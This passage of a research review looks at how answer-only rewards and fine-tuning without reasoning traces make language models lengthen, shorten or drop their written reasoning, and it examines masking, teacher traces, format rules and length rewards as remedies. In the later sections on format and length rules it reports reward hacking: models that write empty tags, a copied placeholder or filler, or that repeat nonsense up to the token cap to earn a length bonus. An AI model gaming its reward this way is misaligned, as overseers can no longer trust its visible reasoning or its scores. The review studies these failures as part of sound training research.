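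To test whether the shift caused the gain in accuracy or only accompanied it, Zhu and colleagues identified eight directions in each layer of the 8B model that separate the two modes. While the trained model wrote its responses, they replaced its activations along those directions with the original model's. Accuracy fell from 41.1% to 24.4%. The original model's accuracy was 18.9%, so the replacement removed three quarters of the gain. It also shortened responses from 7,000 to 4,200 tokens. Doing the same with eight directions chosen for their overall variation removed only 22% of the gain.

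They also exaggerated the effect of the training by multiplying the change in the weights. The model then began to write the marker that ends a thinking block, although no block was open, and its accuracy reached 72%. No multiple raised accuracy above the 74% of the original thinking mode. The reward here seems mostly to have brought back reasoning that the model already had.

Selection for correct answers accounts for the direction of the change. Among responses to the same question, correct ones resembled the thinking mode slightly more than wrong ones did. One GRPO update raised the 8B model's shift by 0.0075, but the same update with advantages shuffled within each group lowered it by 0.0022.

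An update that used only the correct responses raised the shift by 0.0072, almost as much as the full update did. This is the study's closest match to rejection sampling, but it weights the responses differently. In a group of five, GRPO gives a correct response an advantage of 1.79 if it is the only one, but only 0.45 if it is one of four. Responses that were the only correct one in their group came from harder questions and also resembled the thinking mode more. Rejection sampling would weight all correct responses equally and add those from questions the model always gets right, so it would probably push the model less strongly towards longer reasoning.

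### Longer answers to questions already solved

In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that responses to easy questions grew longer under GRPO, even though its advantages are zero when every sampled response is correct. They tracked the average response length on questions that the model already answered correctly every time at the start of training. This average rose on both training and test questions, under GRPO and also under ordinary fine-tuning from the same starting model.

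A question with zero advantage contributes nothing to the update, but updates from other questions still change the model's response to it because the model uses the same weights for every question. Suppose a batch contains the baker's problem, which the model always solves, and a hard geometry problem, which it solves only when it writes "wait" and rechecks a step. Training on the geometry problem makes "wait" more likely after an intermediate result, so the model may also start writing it after "6 × 12 = 72" in the baker's problem. The answer is still 27, so the advantages on the baker's problem stay at zero and training on it doesn't reverse the change.

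Wu and colleagues found that words such as "however" and "wait" became more frequent on both easy and hard questions during reinforcement learning, with the larger increase on the hard ones. This fits the account of a habit that spreads from hard questions to easy ones, but they didn't train a model without the hard questions to see whether the increase would stop.

Their remedy suggests that much of the extra text was unnecessary. When every response to a question was correct, they cut off any that was more than three standard deviations longer than the group's average, so it usually lost its reward. This affected only about 0.5% of responses. With a training cap of 4,000 tokens, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses on AIME 2024 shrank from 15,498 to 3,342 tokens, while its accuracy rose from 30.0% to 43.1%. The cap probably caused part of the shortening.

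The same spill-over could also remove reasoning. If bare answers did better on the contested questions, the model could lose its reasoning on the solved ones too, even though the advantage there is zero.

### Images, where length often stays put

Models that take both images and text often become more accurate under GRPO without writing more. Xiao, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Fast-Slow Thinking for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning*, report that response length changed by between −20% and +10% in earlier models trained by reinforcement learning alone. Their own run on Qwen2.5-VL gave a similar result. When they added a reward for longer or shorter correct responses on geometry questions, length changed a lot but accuracy changed only a little.

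What did change the length, without any length reward, was the difficulty of the questions. They divided the geometry questions by how often the model solved them before training:

- Training only on questions that it solved at most a quarter of the time made responses much longer but barely more accurate.
- Training only on questions that it solved at least three quarters of the time made them shorter and more accurate.

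Xiao and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's length normalisation, which favours short correct responses and long wrong ones. Models give more wrong responses to hard questions, so if this explanation is right, some of the growth in length on those questions comes from the formula rather than from a need for more reasoning.

An instruction-tuned model can lose its written reasoning entirely under answer-only training. In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025), reinforcement learning on such models sharply shortened the responses in the early steps. The responses then stayed short and trivial, even though accuracy improved. A reward for length made them longer again but no more accurate.

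For some visual tasks, developers leave out the reasoning from the beginning. In *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models*, He, Tan and Peng (2026) trained models to classify plants and animals from photographs, with four similar names to choose from. The prompt asked for the answer directly. The reward was 1 only if the whole output exactly matched the correct answer, so any output that included reasoning would have scored 0. Without the paper's own method, this reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on the most specific category from 39.7% to 44.4% for plants and from 40.3% to 46.3% for animals. This shows that direct answers can improve under an answer-only reward, as the earlier calculations allowed. He and colleagues cite other work for the claim that models trained this way can classify better than models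 trained to reason, but they don't make that comparison themselves.

A pilot experiment by Wang, Lin and colleagues in *Think or Not?* (2025) suggests that reasoning is often unnecessary for operating a phone, too. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B to choose the next action on a screen and compared its answers with and without a thinking phase. They report that 52.1% of answers stayed correct without thinking and that 14.5% were correct only without it.

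These two figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. If they are shares of all questions, they add up to 66.6% accuracy without thinking, but the appendix reports 39% without thinking and 67% with it, rising to 58% and 74% after GRPO. Either the percentages are shares of something other than all questions, or the paper contains an error. The pilot may still show that many individual answers didn't need reasoning, but on average the model did considerably better with it.

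### Teaching a model when to skip

Some researchers have used such results to train models that reason only when it pays. In Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, the starting models were distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, which write a long thinking phase before every solution. The method gives a response the advantage

$$A(x,y)=\delta\cdot\mathbf{1}(\text{no thinking})+R(x,y)-\bar R_{\text{ref}}(x),$$

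where $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $\bar R_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's average reward on the question, and $\delta$ is a bonus for skipping the thinking phase, usually 0.05. If the model is right 90% of the time with thinking and 87% without, the bonus makes skipping the better choice. If the rates are 60% and 20%, thinking still wins.

The bonus alone would have no effect, because these models almost never skip the thinking phase unprompted. Zhang and colleagues therefore forced half of the sampled responses to begin by closing the thinking block and the other half with an ordinary opening word. The table shows the effect of training.

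| Model and test | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens | Responses without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 79.0 → 83.1 | 978 → 480 | 86.9% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 80.6 → 82.0 | 4,887 → 1,782 | 76.8% |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 29.4 → 31.0 | 12,073 → 6,679 | 40.4% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 87.9 → 91.0 | 682 → 309 | 99.6% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 90.2 → 92.0 | 3,674 → 1,875 | 76.6% |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 53.5 → 55.6 | 10,306 → 8,599 | 6.3% |

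These models still write out a solution when they skip thinking. The 7B model averaged 309 tokens on GSM8K, so it had dropped a long exploratory phase but kept some of its written reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues also trained the 1.5B model with $\delta=0$, so skipping thinking earned no bonus. The model still skipped it on 70.4% of GSM8K questions and 50.0% of MATH-500 questions, but on only 0.2% of AIME questions. Average accuracy over the three tests rose by 5.5 points, more than with any positive bonus. Before training, the model was less accurate on GSM8K when forced to skip thinking (69.8%, against 79.0%), so training must have improved its solutions without thinking, taught it which questions to skip thinking on, or both. A reward for correct answers alone led the model to leave out its thinking phase on easy questions, once the samples included solutions both with and without thinking.

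Plain GRPO on the same model never learned to skip thinking, because it had no responses without thinking to learn from. The average length on MATH-500 fell to around 3,500 tokens and then gradually rose. Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall to the loss of responses that would have hit the token limit.

The comparison also included a form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. For each question, the researchers sampled responses with and without thinking and kept the correct ones from whichever mode succeeded more often, choosing the mode without thinking if there was a tie. After training, the 7B model skipped thinking on 66.5% of GSM8K questions and 10.0% of AIME questions, and its average accuracy fell by 3.7 points. The 1.5B model's average accuracy fell by 5.1 points, and it skipped thinking more often on AIME (21.0%) than on GSM8K (8.8%), the reverse of the intended pattern. One round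 of imitation taught the models to skip thinking, but it taught them much less well when to do so. Because the filter compared the two modes on each question, this result isn't evidence about an ordinary answer-only filter.

TON, the method that Wang and colleagues built on their phone pilot, has two stages. The first is ordinary fine-tuning on examples with reasoning, with a random half of the reasoning blocks replaced by blank lines. For most tasks, the model itself writes the reasoning when given the correct answer, much as STaR did with its hints. The second stage is GRPO with rewards for the answer and the layout. A blank block meets the layout requirement, and there is no bonus for brevity. The results below give accuracy, then average tokens.

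| Task and model | Before training | Plain GRPO | TON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects, 3B | 64.0%, 306 | 93.5%, 227 | 98.5%, 28 |
| School geometry, 3B | 36%, 924 | 37%, 272 | 51%, 96 |
| School geometry, 7B | 38%, 939 | 44%, 1,069 | 61%, 112 |

On the phone task, the 3B version of TON matched plain GRPO's accuracy of 59% for fully correct actions while cutting the output per task from 3,664 to 922 tokens. The accuracy gains on counting and geometry are harder to attribute to skipping, because plain GRPO had no fine-tuning stage on those tasks. Plain GRPO also removed much of the 3B model's reasoning on geometry, shortening its responses by 71% while accuracy rose by one point.

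During the second stage, the share of blank reasoning blocks kept rising along with the reward. Wang and colleagues also tried to get the same behaviour from a prompt alone, which told the model it could leave the block blank on simple questions and encouraged it to do so. With this prompt, the model skipped its reasoning twice on geometry and never on the phone task, across all the responses sampled in training and testing.

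### Chosen omission and collapse

TON and AdaptThink remove a lot of text, as the collapses did, so response length alone doesn't distinguish them from a collapse. How the reasoning varies across questions is more informative. AdaptThink's 7B model skipped thinking on nearly every GSM8K question but on only one in 16 AIME responses. When TON models did reason, their reasoning was about as long as under plain GRPO. The collapsed audio model, by contrast, wrote at most three words of reasoning on every question in the logged sample.

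AdaptThink also samples both modes throughout training, so the model can return to thinking if thinking starts to work better. TON has no such safeguard. Its share of blank blocks could in principle keep rising until no response contained reasoning, and only the reward could prevent this.

To check whether a trained model can skip its reasoning on some questions without losing accuracy, developers could force it to reason on those questions. If accuracy rises noticeably, the model needed the reasoning it skipped.

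### Why the outcomes differ

The outcome seems to depend most on whether the samples include responses without reasoning. In the AdaptThink and TON experiments, plain GRPO had almost no such responses to select, even with a prompt that encouraged them, and the models kept their thinking phase. Once the researchers introduced such responses, the same kind of reward made them common. The two audio models, only one of which had been trained to reason at length, also fit this pattern.

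How much the reasoning helps then affects whether selection favors more or less of it. On AIME, Qwen3-8B was more than four times as accurate with thinking as without, and its reasoning grew longer. Reasoning also became more common on parity, where answers without it were guesses. It disappeared from the audio model, whose training accuracy barely depended on it. On Netflix's query-sensitivity task, however, Qwen's reasoning shrank even though it had helped before training.

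Difficulty matters partly because it affects that benefit, as AdaptThink's results with no bonus show. It also determines which questions produce updates in GRPO. A dataset that is hard for one model may be easy for a stronger one, so training on the same questions could lengthen the weaker model's reasoning and shorten the stronger model's.

The prompt has less influence than one might expect. Qwen3 wrote more even with its thinking switched off, and the game-playing agents wrote less even though their prompt asked for reasoning. A prompt mainly determines the form of the first samples, and the reward can then move the model away from that form. In the plant and animal experiment, the prompt and the reward both required a bare answer, so the reward could not move the model away from the prompted format.

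All four factors favoured written reasoning in the early work on rejection sampling. The worked examples in STaR's prompts probably kept bare answers rare, and the questions were hard for its model. On CommonsenseQA, the model trained with reasoning scored 72.5% and the one trained without it scored 60.0%. If reasoned and bare responses from a single model had succeeded at those rates, each round would have multiplied the odds of reasoning by 1.2. A small preference for bare answers also had little time to build up, because STaR used restarts and the RFT experiments ran for a single round. The studies mostly measured accuracy, so they could have missed a modest loss of reasoning.

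## What happens when the training examples contain no reasoning trace?

In rejection sampling, responses without reasoning become training targets if they pass the filter, usually alongside responses that include reasoning. In the odds-rule example, responses without reasoning made up 13% of the first training set. In the closest measured case, none of the training examples has a reasoning trace. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang took models that had learned to reason between tags and fine-tuned them on ordinary chemistry questions and answers. The answers were a fixed set that the models hadn't written, so the study involved no rejection sampling.

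The answers in these training examples explained the solution and then gave the result, but had no separate reasoning block. A model trained on them can therefore stop writing a reasoning block and still show some working in its answer. The study's measures don't include that working.

### How the study measures the loss

Twist and colleagues sort responses by what happens to the reasoning block:

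- Valid reasoning is complete, non-empty and separable from the answer.
- Empty reasoning consists of the tags with nothing between them.
- Missing reasoning means that the response has no block to extract.
- Truncated reasoning begins but never reaches its closing tag, either because the model hits the token limit or because it stops early.

They also report accuracy over all responses and accuracy over only those with valid reasoning. If 60 of 100 responses have valid reasoning and 59 of those 60 are correct, the second accuracy is 98%, regardless of how many of the other 40 are correct. In their view, the typical sign of collapse is a falling valid reasoning rate with a steady second accuracy, which means the model reasons less often but still succeeds when it does.

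The researchers tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Qwen3-8B, Nemotron-7B, Olmo-3-7B and Llama-R1-8B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They trained each model on 2,674 chemistry examples for three passes, with two random seeds, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Every 100 steps, they tested the models with greedy decoding on 256 questions each from chemistry, GSM8K and EvalPlus, a programming benchmark.

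They also compared examples that had an empty reasoning block before each answer with examples that had no reasoning tags. Each cell in the table gives accuracy and then the valid reasoning rate, both in percent. The last two columns give results at the end of training.

| Model | Test | Before fine-tuning | Tags omitted | Empty tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chemistry | 28.9, 73.0 | 52.3, 0.0 | 54.1, 0.0 |
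| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 95.3, 98.4 | 96.3, 96.3 | 79.5, 60.2 |
| Nemotron-7B | Chemistry | 34.0, 73.0 | 53.5, 0.0 | 51.4, 0.0 |
| Nemotron-7B | GSM8K | 94.5, 100.0 | 92.4, 99.4 | 93.0, 99.8 |
| Llama-R1-8B | Chemistry | 32.4, 57.4 | 54.5, 0.2 | 43.2, 70.9 |
| Llama-R1-8B | GSM8K | 85.9, 93.8 | 69.9, 58.6 | 70.1, 100.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Chemistry | 23.8, 83.6 | 19.9, 59.2 | 22.9, 61.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | GSM8K | 96.5, 99.6 | 41.4, 44.9 | 74.8, 79.7 |

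In both formats, Qwen and Nemotron stopped producing valid reasoning on chemistry, while their accuracy rose to between 51% and 54%. With empty tags, Qwen's valid reasoning rate fell to about 10% after 400 steps and reached 0% by step 700, just after its first pass through the data.

Part of the gain in accuracy came from completing more responses. Before fine-tuning, 27% of Qwen's chemistry responses were cut off before they gave an answer. But the fine-tuned model, which scored 54.1% without a reasoning block, also beat the original model's 39.6% on responses where it completed its reasoning.

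How quickly a model stops writing out its reasoning when no training example contains any is a poor guide to how quickly it would stop under rejection sampling, where the training set mixes examples with and without reasoning. Greedy decoding may also make the change look faster than it is, because a model that would skip its reasoning in 60% of sampled responses could skip it in every greedy one.

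### What the accuracy of the surviving reasoning shows

Qwen's GSM8K results with empty tags come closest to the pattern Twist and colleagues describe. Only 60% of responses had valid reasoning and overall accuracy fell to about 80%, but 98% of the responses with valid reasoning were correct. They say only that this is consistent with the loss of valid reasoning contributing to the fall in accuracy.

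The fall in accuracy came almost entirely from reasoning that the model began and didn't finish. Of all responses, 21.7% had empty reasoning blocks and 18.2% had truncated reasoning. The 60.2% with valid reasoning were right 98.4% of the time, so they contribute 59.2 points to the overall accuracy of 79.5%. If truncated responses all count as wrong, the other 20.3 points must come from responses with empty blocks. Those responses were then right about 93% of the time, so skipping the reasoning block lowered accuracy only slightly on these questions.

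Even the small difference between 98% and 93% doesn't measure the benefit of reasoning, because the two groups contain different questions. Qwen may have kept its reasoning on questions it would have solved anyway. Truncation adds another selection effect. If the model tends to leave its reasoning unfinished on hard questions, the second accuracy figure excludes those failures, which makes the surviving reasoning look better.

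Twist and colleagues checked whether the surviving group was stable. At the last checkpoint, 152 of the 256 questions had valid reasoning and a correct answer, and about 147 of these also had both 400 steps earlier. A fixed group of easy questions could therefore have produced the high accuracy, but a constantly changing mix didn't. In a separate check, GPT-5-mini judged 94 of 100 valid traces correct before fine-tuning and 92 of 100 afterwards. Easy questions could explain this result too, since the check covers only the traces that survived. A fairer test would force the fine-tuned model to reason on all 256 questions.

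Training with empty tags damaged Llama-R1-8B differently. The model still wrote valid reasoning for every GSM8K question, but its accuracy fell from 85.9% to 70.1%. The valid reasoning rate does not measure this decline.

### Empty tags or no tags

Whether the training examples contained empty reasoning tags or no tags made a large difference for Qwen, Llama and Olmo. On GSM8K, Qwen kept its reasoning when the tags were absent and lost much of it when they were empty, while Llama and Olmo did better with empty tags. For all three, the model's own template produces the more harmful format by default. Nemotron's results barely depended on the format.

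For Qwen, the reason may be that its template marks the non-thinking mode with an empty block. Training on thousands of empty blocks could teach the model to choose that mode everywhere, while training without tags might teach it something narrower about chemistry. Twist and colleagues don't test this explanation.

Nearly all of Olmo's losses were truncations. Its template places the opening tag in the prompt, so the model is already inside a reasoning block when it starts to write. On chemistry, most truncated responses ran to the limit of 32,768 tokens. On GSM8K with tags omitted in training, about 55% of responses were truncated, but almost none of them reached the limit. Olmo may have learned to go straight to its explanation and answer, written them inside the open block and stopped. The parser would count such a response as truncated even if it contained the right number.

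Models often lost the most written reasoning on the kind of question used for training. When Twist and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on mathematical word problems with empty reasoning tags, its valid reasoning disappeared on GSM8K and collapsed on chemistry, but the model kept much more of it on programming. After training on programming examples, reasoning collapsed most clearly on programming. Qwen3-14B also lost its reasoning on chemistry, so the problem isn't limited to the smallest models. Lower learning rates generally delayed the loss, but the models also learned less about chemistry.

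### Leaving the empty block out of the loss

Loss masking keeps the training examples as they are but excludes chosen tokens from the training loss, so the model sees those tokens without learning to write them. Write $x$ for the question, $e$ for the empty block and $y$ for the explanation and answer. Ignoring the question's own tokens, the loss on one example is

$$-\log\pi_\theta(e\mid x)\;-\;\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,e).$$

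The first term teaches the model to respond to a question with an empty block, and the second teaches it what to write after an empty block. Masking the block removes the first term.

The study compares two masks. "Masked-think" excludes only the empty block, and "response-only" excludes the question as well. On the baker's problem, they would work like this:

| Part of the training example | No mask | Masked-think | Response-only |
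|---|---|---|---|
| "A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 45 rolls. How many are left?" | In the loss | In the loss | Left out |
| Opening and closing reasoning tags with nothing between them | In the loss | Left out | Left out |
| "Six trays of 12 make 72 rolls. 72 − 45 = 27. The answer is 27." | In the loss | In the loss | In the loss |

Twist and colleagues released a package called thinkpack that applies either mask. *Qwen3 Best Practices*, from the developers of the fine-tuning toolkit swift, recommends an option that ignores the loss on empty blocks when the data has no reasoning. Qwen's guide to the toolkit, *ms swift*, includes the same option.

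Twist and colleagues also tried a more expensive remedy, adding reasoning traces written by a teacher model, GPT-5-mini. They gave it each question with its answer and asked for a concise summary of the steps between them. The next table compares the three remedies, again listing accuracy first and then the valid reasoning rate.

| Model | Test | Masked-think | Response-only | Teacher traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
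| Qwen3-8B | Chemistry | 42.8, 81.4 | 45.1, 83.0 | 50.8, 99.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 96.5, 99.8 | 96.5, 99.6 | 96.7, 99.6 |
| Nemotron-7B | Chemistry | 44.3, 75.4 | 50.0, 82.0 | 44.7, 97.9 |
| Nemotron-7B | GSM8K | 94.7, 100.0 | 92.6, 100.0 | 92.8, 100.0 |
| Llama-R1-8B | Chemistry | 41.8, 61.7 | 38.9, 53.7 | 55.3, 98.2 |
| Llama-R1-8B | GSM8K | 71.7, 100.0 | 77.5, 99.0 | 68.4, 100.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Chemistry | 20.7, 61.9 | 31.8, 71.3 | 10.9, 23.6 |
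| Olmo-3-7B | GSM8K | 64.8, 69.3 | 49.8, 52.5 | 21.1, 21.9 |

Both masks preserved most of Qwen's and Nemotron's chemistry reasoning, which was completely lost without them. For Llama, masked-think did slightly worse on chemistry than plain empty tags (62% valid reasoning, against 71%), so most of masked-think's improvement over the default came from including the tags.

Masking reduced Qwen's chemistry accuracy by about ten points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The difference again comes from unfinished reasoning that never reached an answer. When the masked models did finish reasoning, they were correct 52% to 54% of the time, about the same as the unmasked models without a reasoning block. Even completed reasoning gave Qwen no visible advantage on these questions.

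An answer-only filter would act on that difference. Suppose a single model were right 43% of the time when it attempted to reason, whether or not it finished, and 54% of the time when it skipped the reasoning block. Under the odds rule, each round would then multiply the odds of reasoning by about 0.8. Masking could preserve the reasoning in one round of fine-tuning, but the filter would still make it less likely in the next.

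Masking also depends on the tags. If a response with an empty reasoning block passes the filter in a rejection-sampling loop, developers could mask the block or discard the response. Neither rule would cover the audio model's one-word reasoning, and a bare answer from a model that doesn't use tags has no block to mask.

### When teacher traces fail

Teacher-written traces gave the highest valid reasoning rates on chemistry for three of the four models, even though 10% of the training examples contained no reasoning. GPT-5-mini produced a usable trace for 2,408 of the 2,674 questions, and the rest stayed in the training set in each model's default format. This training set is the closest the study comes to the mixed data that rejection sampling would produce. The examples without traces had almost no visible effect under greedy decoding, but more responses might have lacked reasoning under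 random sampling, which a rejection-sampling loop needs.

The same teacher traces produced the worst result in the table when used on Olmo. Valid reasoning fell to 22% on GSM8K and 24% on chemistry. In the GSM8K run that Twist and colleagues examined more closely, 79% of responses were truncated, though none had reached the token limit. Olmo stopped without closing its reasoning block, even though the teacher-written examples all contained closing tags. The researchers suggest a conflict with Olmo's earlier reinforcement learning as the cause but didn't test it.

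In a second study, *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) found that Olmo can be taught new material without this damage. They fine-tuned the same Olmo model on medical questions whose answers had no reasoning traces. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its average response by 29%, from 4,612 to 3,273 tokens. This is far from a complete collapse, but an average can't show whether every response became shorter or some lost their reasoning entirely.

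Shenfeld and colleagues' alternative uses the model as its own teacher. One copy of the model answers a question unaided, while a second copy sees the question and the example answer. Training then moves the first copy's token probabilities towards the second's. Because the second copy still reasons in the model's usual style, the first isn't pushed towards the short answers in the data. This method raised accuracy to 43.7%, with responses averaging 4,180 tokens. It took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and they found it difficult to make a non-reasoning model start reasoning this way.

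Such gains may not extend to new problems. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested two related methods, but not Shenfeld's, on Qwen3 and Olmo models. They found that the reported improvements didn't consistently carry over to unseen questions, and they attribute most of the improvement to overfitting or to the transfer of reasoning the models could already do.

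Developers can also train a separate model to supply the missing reasoning. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, Korman (2026) trained an "inverse model" to write reasoning for a given question and answer, much as STaR did with its hints. Korman kept a trace only if the main model, Qwen3-0.6B, gave the right answer after reading it, then fine-tuned the main model on these traces and its own correct responses. On hard problems in Countdown, a game of combining four numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 8% to 19%, and the method beat plain rejection sampling, which can't learn from problems the model never solves.

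But this filter has the same gap as the original one. Korman notes that an inverse model that only repeated the answer would do very well when tested on whether its traces lead to correct answers. The method avoids training on empty reasoning only as long as the inverse model keeps writing real steps.

### Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning without traces

Fine-tuning is often followed by reinforcement learning, so missing traces could also affect what a model learns later. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested this on Llama 3.2 3B. They fine-tuned it on 43,500 mathematics questions in two versions. In one, each target contained a long reasoning trace followed by a solution. In the other, they removed the trace but kept the solution, which still showed its working. They then applied GRPO with an answer-only reward under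 three kinds of weak supervision:

- In the scarce-data runs, the model trained on only eight questions.
- In the noisy runs, 70% of the questions had a wrong answer key, taken from the model's own most common mistake.
- In the majority-vote runs, there was no answer key, and a response earned a reward for matching the most common answer among 16 samples.

The researchers repeated the comparison after training the base model on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. With that extra training, the model fine-tuned on traces improved under all three conditions (scarce data, noisy labels and majority voting) and did best in each. The model fine-tuned without traces improved only modestly, and only with noisy labels. Without the extra training, the model fine-tuned on traces improved modestly with scarce data and majority voting but not with noisy labels, and the model fine-tuned without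 traces stayed flat or got worse under all three conditions.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on explicit traces is necessary for substantial learning under weak supervision. They argue that models without it memorize answers. In an earlier experiment with eight questions, the instruction-tuned Llama came within 1% of its highest training reward after 55 steps and gained 10.8 points on MATH-500, while a Qwen math model took 302 steps and gained 29.7 points. A judge model also rated Llama's reasoning as supporting its correct answers much less often than Qwen's did, and fine-tuning on traces increased how often the reasoning was rated as supporting them. Each set of ratings covered only eight questions, with 16 responses per question.

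"Necessary" is a strong word for results from one 3-billion-parameter model in one subject. The two fine-tuning sets also differed in size, at about 1 billion tokens with traces and 0.27 billion without. Rahman and colleagues consider the difference negligible next to the 52 billion tokens of extra training. That doesn't apply to the runs without extra training, where the model fine-tuned on traces saw nearly four times as much fine-tuning text.

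The study also used a model that never had a reasoning block, so it doesn't test whether a reasoning model that has lost its traces can recover them. It does show that omitting traces can leave a model poorly prepared for reinforcement learning. The GSM8K experiment by Tsilivis and colleagues is more encouraging because the same Llama base model learned to write full solutions with a reliable answer key.

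## Do format and length rules preserve reasoning or only text?

The easiest way to keep answers without reasoning out of a training set is to reject them. A rejection-sampling filter can require a correct answer and a non-empty reasoning block, and a reinforcement-learning reward can deduct points when the block is missing or empty. Neither rule needs human labels or a second model. But both only check that the reasoning block contains text, so a model can satisfy this check with text that contributes nothing to its answer.

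Some format rewards check even less. *SATQuest* (2025), which covers training models on logic problems, includes the code for two rewards adapted from the open-source library Open-R1. One gives a quarter of a point for each of the four reasoning and answer tags that appears exactly once. The other checks for a reasoning block followed by an answer block, and gives a score equal to the share of the response that the two blocks take up. Its search pattern accepts a reasoning block of any length, even an empty one. A response to the baker's problem containing only the four tags and the number 27 would get full marks from both.

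*Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) adds a minimum length to its format reward, requiring at least 100 characters of reasoning to stop the model from writing only a few words before answering. The table shows how filters based on these rules would treat five responses to the baker's problem, all with the correct answer.

| Reasoning before the answer 27 | Answer only | Tags present | Non-empty block | 100 characters |
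|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tags and no text | Keep | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Tags with nothing between them | Keep | Keep | Reject | Reject |
| "27" | Keep | Keep | Keep | Reject |
| The question, copied out twice | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| "Six trays of 12 make 72 rolls. 72 − 45 = 27." | Keep | Keep | Keep | Reject |

The worked solution has 44 characters and the copied question has 159, so the strictest rule rejects the only response that contains reasoning. Raising the minimum would reject more short solutions, while a little more copying would be enough to meet it.

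### Selection continues inside the tags

A filter that rejects empty reasoning blocks removes every bare answer, but the odds rule still applies to the remaining responses. If responses with a single word in the reasoning block are right more often than those with real reasoning, they become more common, just as bare answers would have. The filter may be enough for a developer who plans a single round of training, but over many rounds it mostly delays the loss of written reasoning.

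A penalty is weaker than a filter because bare answers can still earn more reward after the deduction. If bare answers are right 80% of the time and reasoned ones 60%, a deduction of 0.1 leaves bare answers with an average reward of 0.7, against 0.6 for reasoned ones. The deduction would have to exceed 0.2 to favor reasoned answers, and even then the model could avoid it by writing one word between the tags, as the audio model did with "sheep".

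In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) report a case where the written reasoning had even less content, after GRPO training with an answer-only reward. Their prompt showed the layout with the placeholder "reasoning process here" between the reasoning tags. By the end of training on Futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, Llama 3.2 3B was writing that placeholder as its reasoning.

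Loose format rules can also produce too much text. When the format reward in *Ring-Zero* required only a reasoning block, responses quickly grew longer while the reward stayed flat, and the raw text showed that the model was exploiting the rule. For the main training, the format reward also required answer tags followed immediately by the end of the response, and gave no credit otherwise.

*InftyThink+* (2026) uses no format reward. Its model reasons over several rounds, and a program must split each output into reasoning and a summary to build the next prompt. A malformed output ends the attempt, so the task reward already penalizes it. The paper argues that adding a format reward could encourage the model to match the template rather than reason well.

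### Three length rewards at Netflix

Length rules require responses of more than a few words. After Qwen's reasoning became shorter on Netflix's yes/no tasks, Dong and colleagues tried three ways of rewarding length, all with GRPO. Let $r$ be 1 for a correct label and 0 otherwise, $L$ the response length in tokens, $L^*$ a target of 1,000 tokens, and $\lambda$ a constant of 0.0002.

- The unbounded bonus rises with length and never stops. The paper gives no formula, but the simplest version is $r+\lambda L$.
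- The target penalty deducts points for falling short of the target: $r+\lambda\min(0,\,L-L^*)$.
- The conditional bonus pays $r+\lambda L$ if the answer is correct and $L<L^*$. Otherwise it pays only $r$.

The results below give macro-F1, averaged over five runs, and then the average length in tokens.

| Training | Query sensitivity | Title quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.805, 300 | 0.539, 280 |
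| Answer-only reward | 0.749, 170 | 0.519, 150 |
| Unbounded bonus | 0.210, 8,192 | 0.185, 8,192 |
| Target penalty | 0.760, 990 | 0.525, 950 |
| Conditional bonus | 0.851, 980 | 0.572, 960 |

The target penalty provides the most direct evidence that longer responses don't necessarily contain more reasoning. It made responses almost six times as long as the answer-only reward did, but F1 on query sensitivity rose by only 0.011, barely more than the variation between runs. Dong and colleagues say the model added coherent filler and then guessed.

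Comparing the scores that the three rewards give a short correct response, a long correct one and a long wrong one shows why their effects differed so much. The calculation uses the same $\lambda$ and target for all three rewards, although the paper states these values only for the conditional bonus.

| Response | Answer only | Unbounded bonus | Target penalty | Conditional bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
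| Correct, 100 tokens | 1 | 1.02 | 0.82 | 1.02 |
| Correct, 900 tokens | 1 | 1.18 | 0.98 | 1.18 |
| Wrong, 900 tokens | 0 | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0 |

With the unbounded bonus, a wrong 8,192-token response would earn 1.64, more than the correct 900-token response, so the model repeated nonsense until it reached the cap. Since the average length equals the cap, practically every response must have reached it, and many were probably cut off before they gave an answer.

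He et al. also give examples of two Qwen3 models repeating themselves in cycles when trained with a reward for long responses. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO reduced an audio model's responses to almost nothing. With a reward for reasoning steps, the responses kept growing unless the researchers also penalized length.

For correct responses below the target, the target penalty and the conditional bonus reward extra length equally. Under both, going from 100 to 900 tokens raises the reward by 0.16. They differ on wrong responses, and GRPO's normalisation magnifies the difference. Suppose all four sampled responses to a question are wrong, two with 100 tokens and two with 900. Under the target penalty, the rewards are −0.18, −0.18, −0.02 and −0.02, which GRPO normalises to advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1. The model is then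 trained to write longer wrong responses as strongly as if the gap in reward were large. Under the conditional bonus, all four rewards are zero, so the question has no effect on training. This difference may explain much of the gap between 0.760 and 0.851, though Dong and colleagues didn't test it separately.

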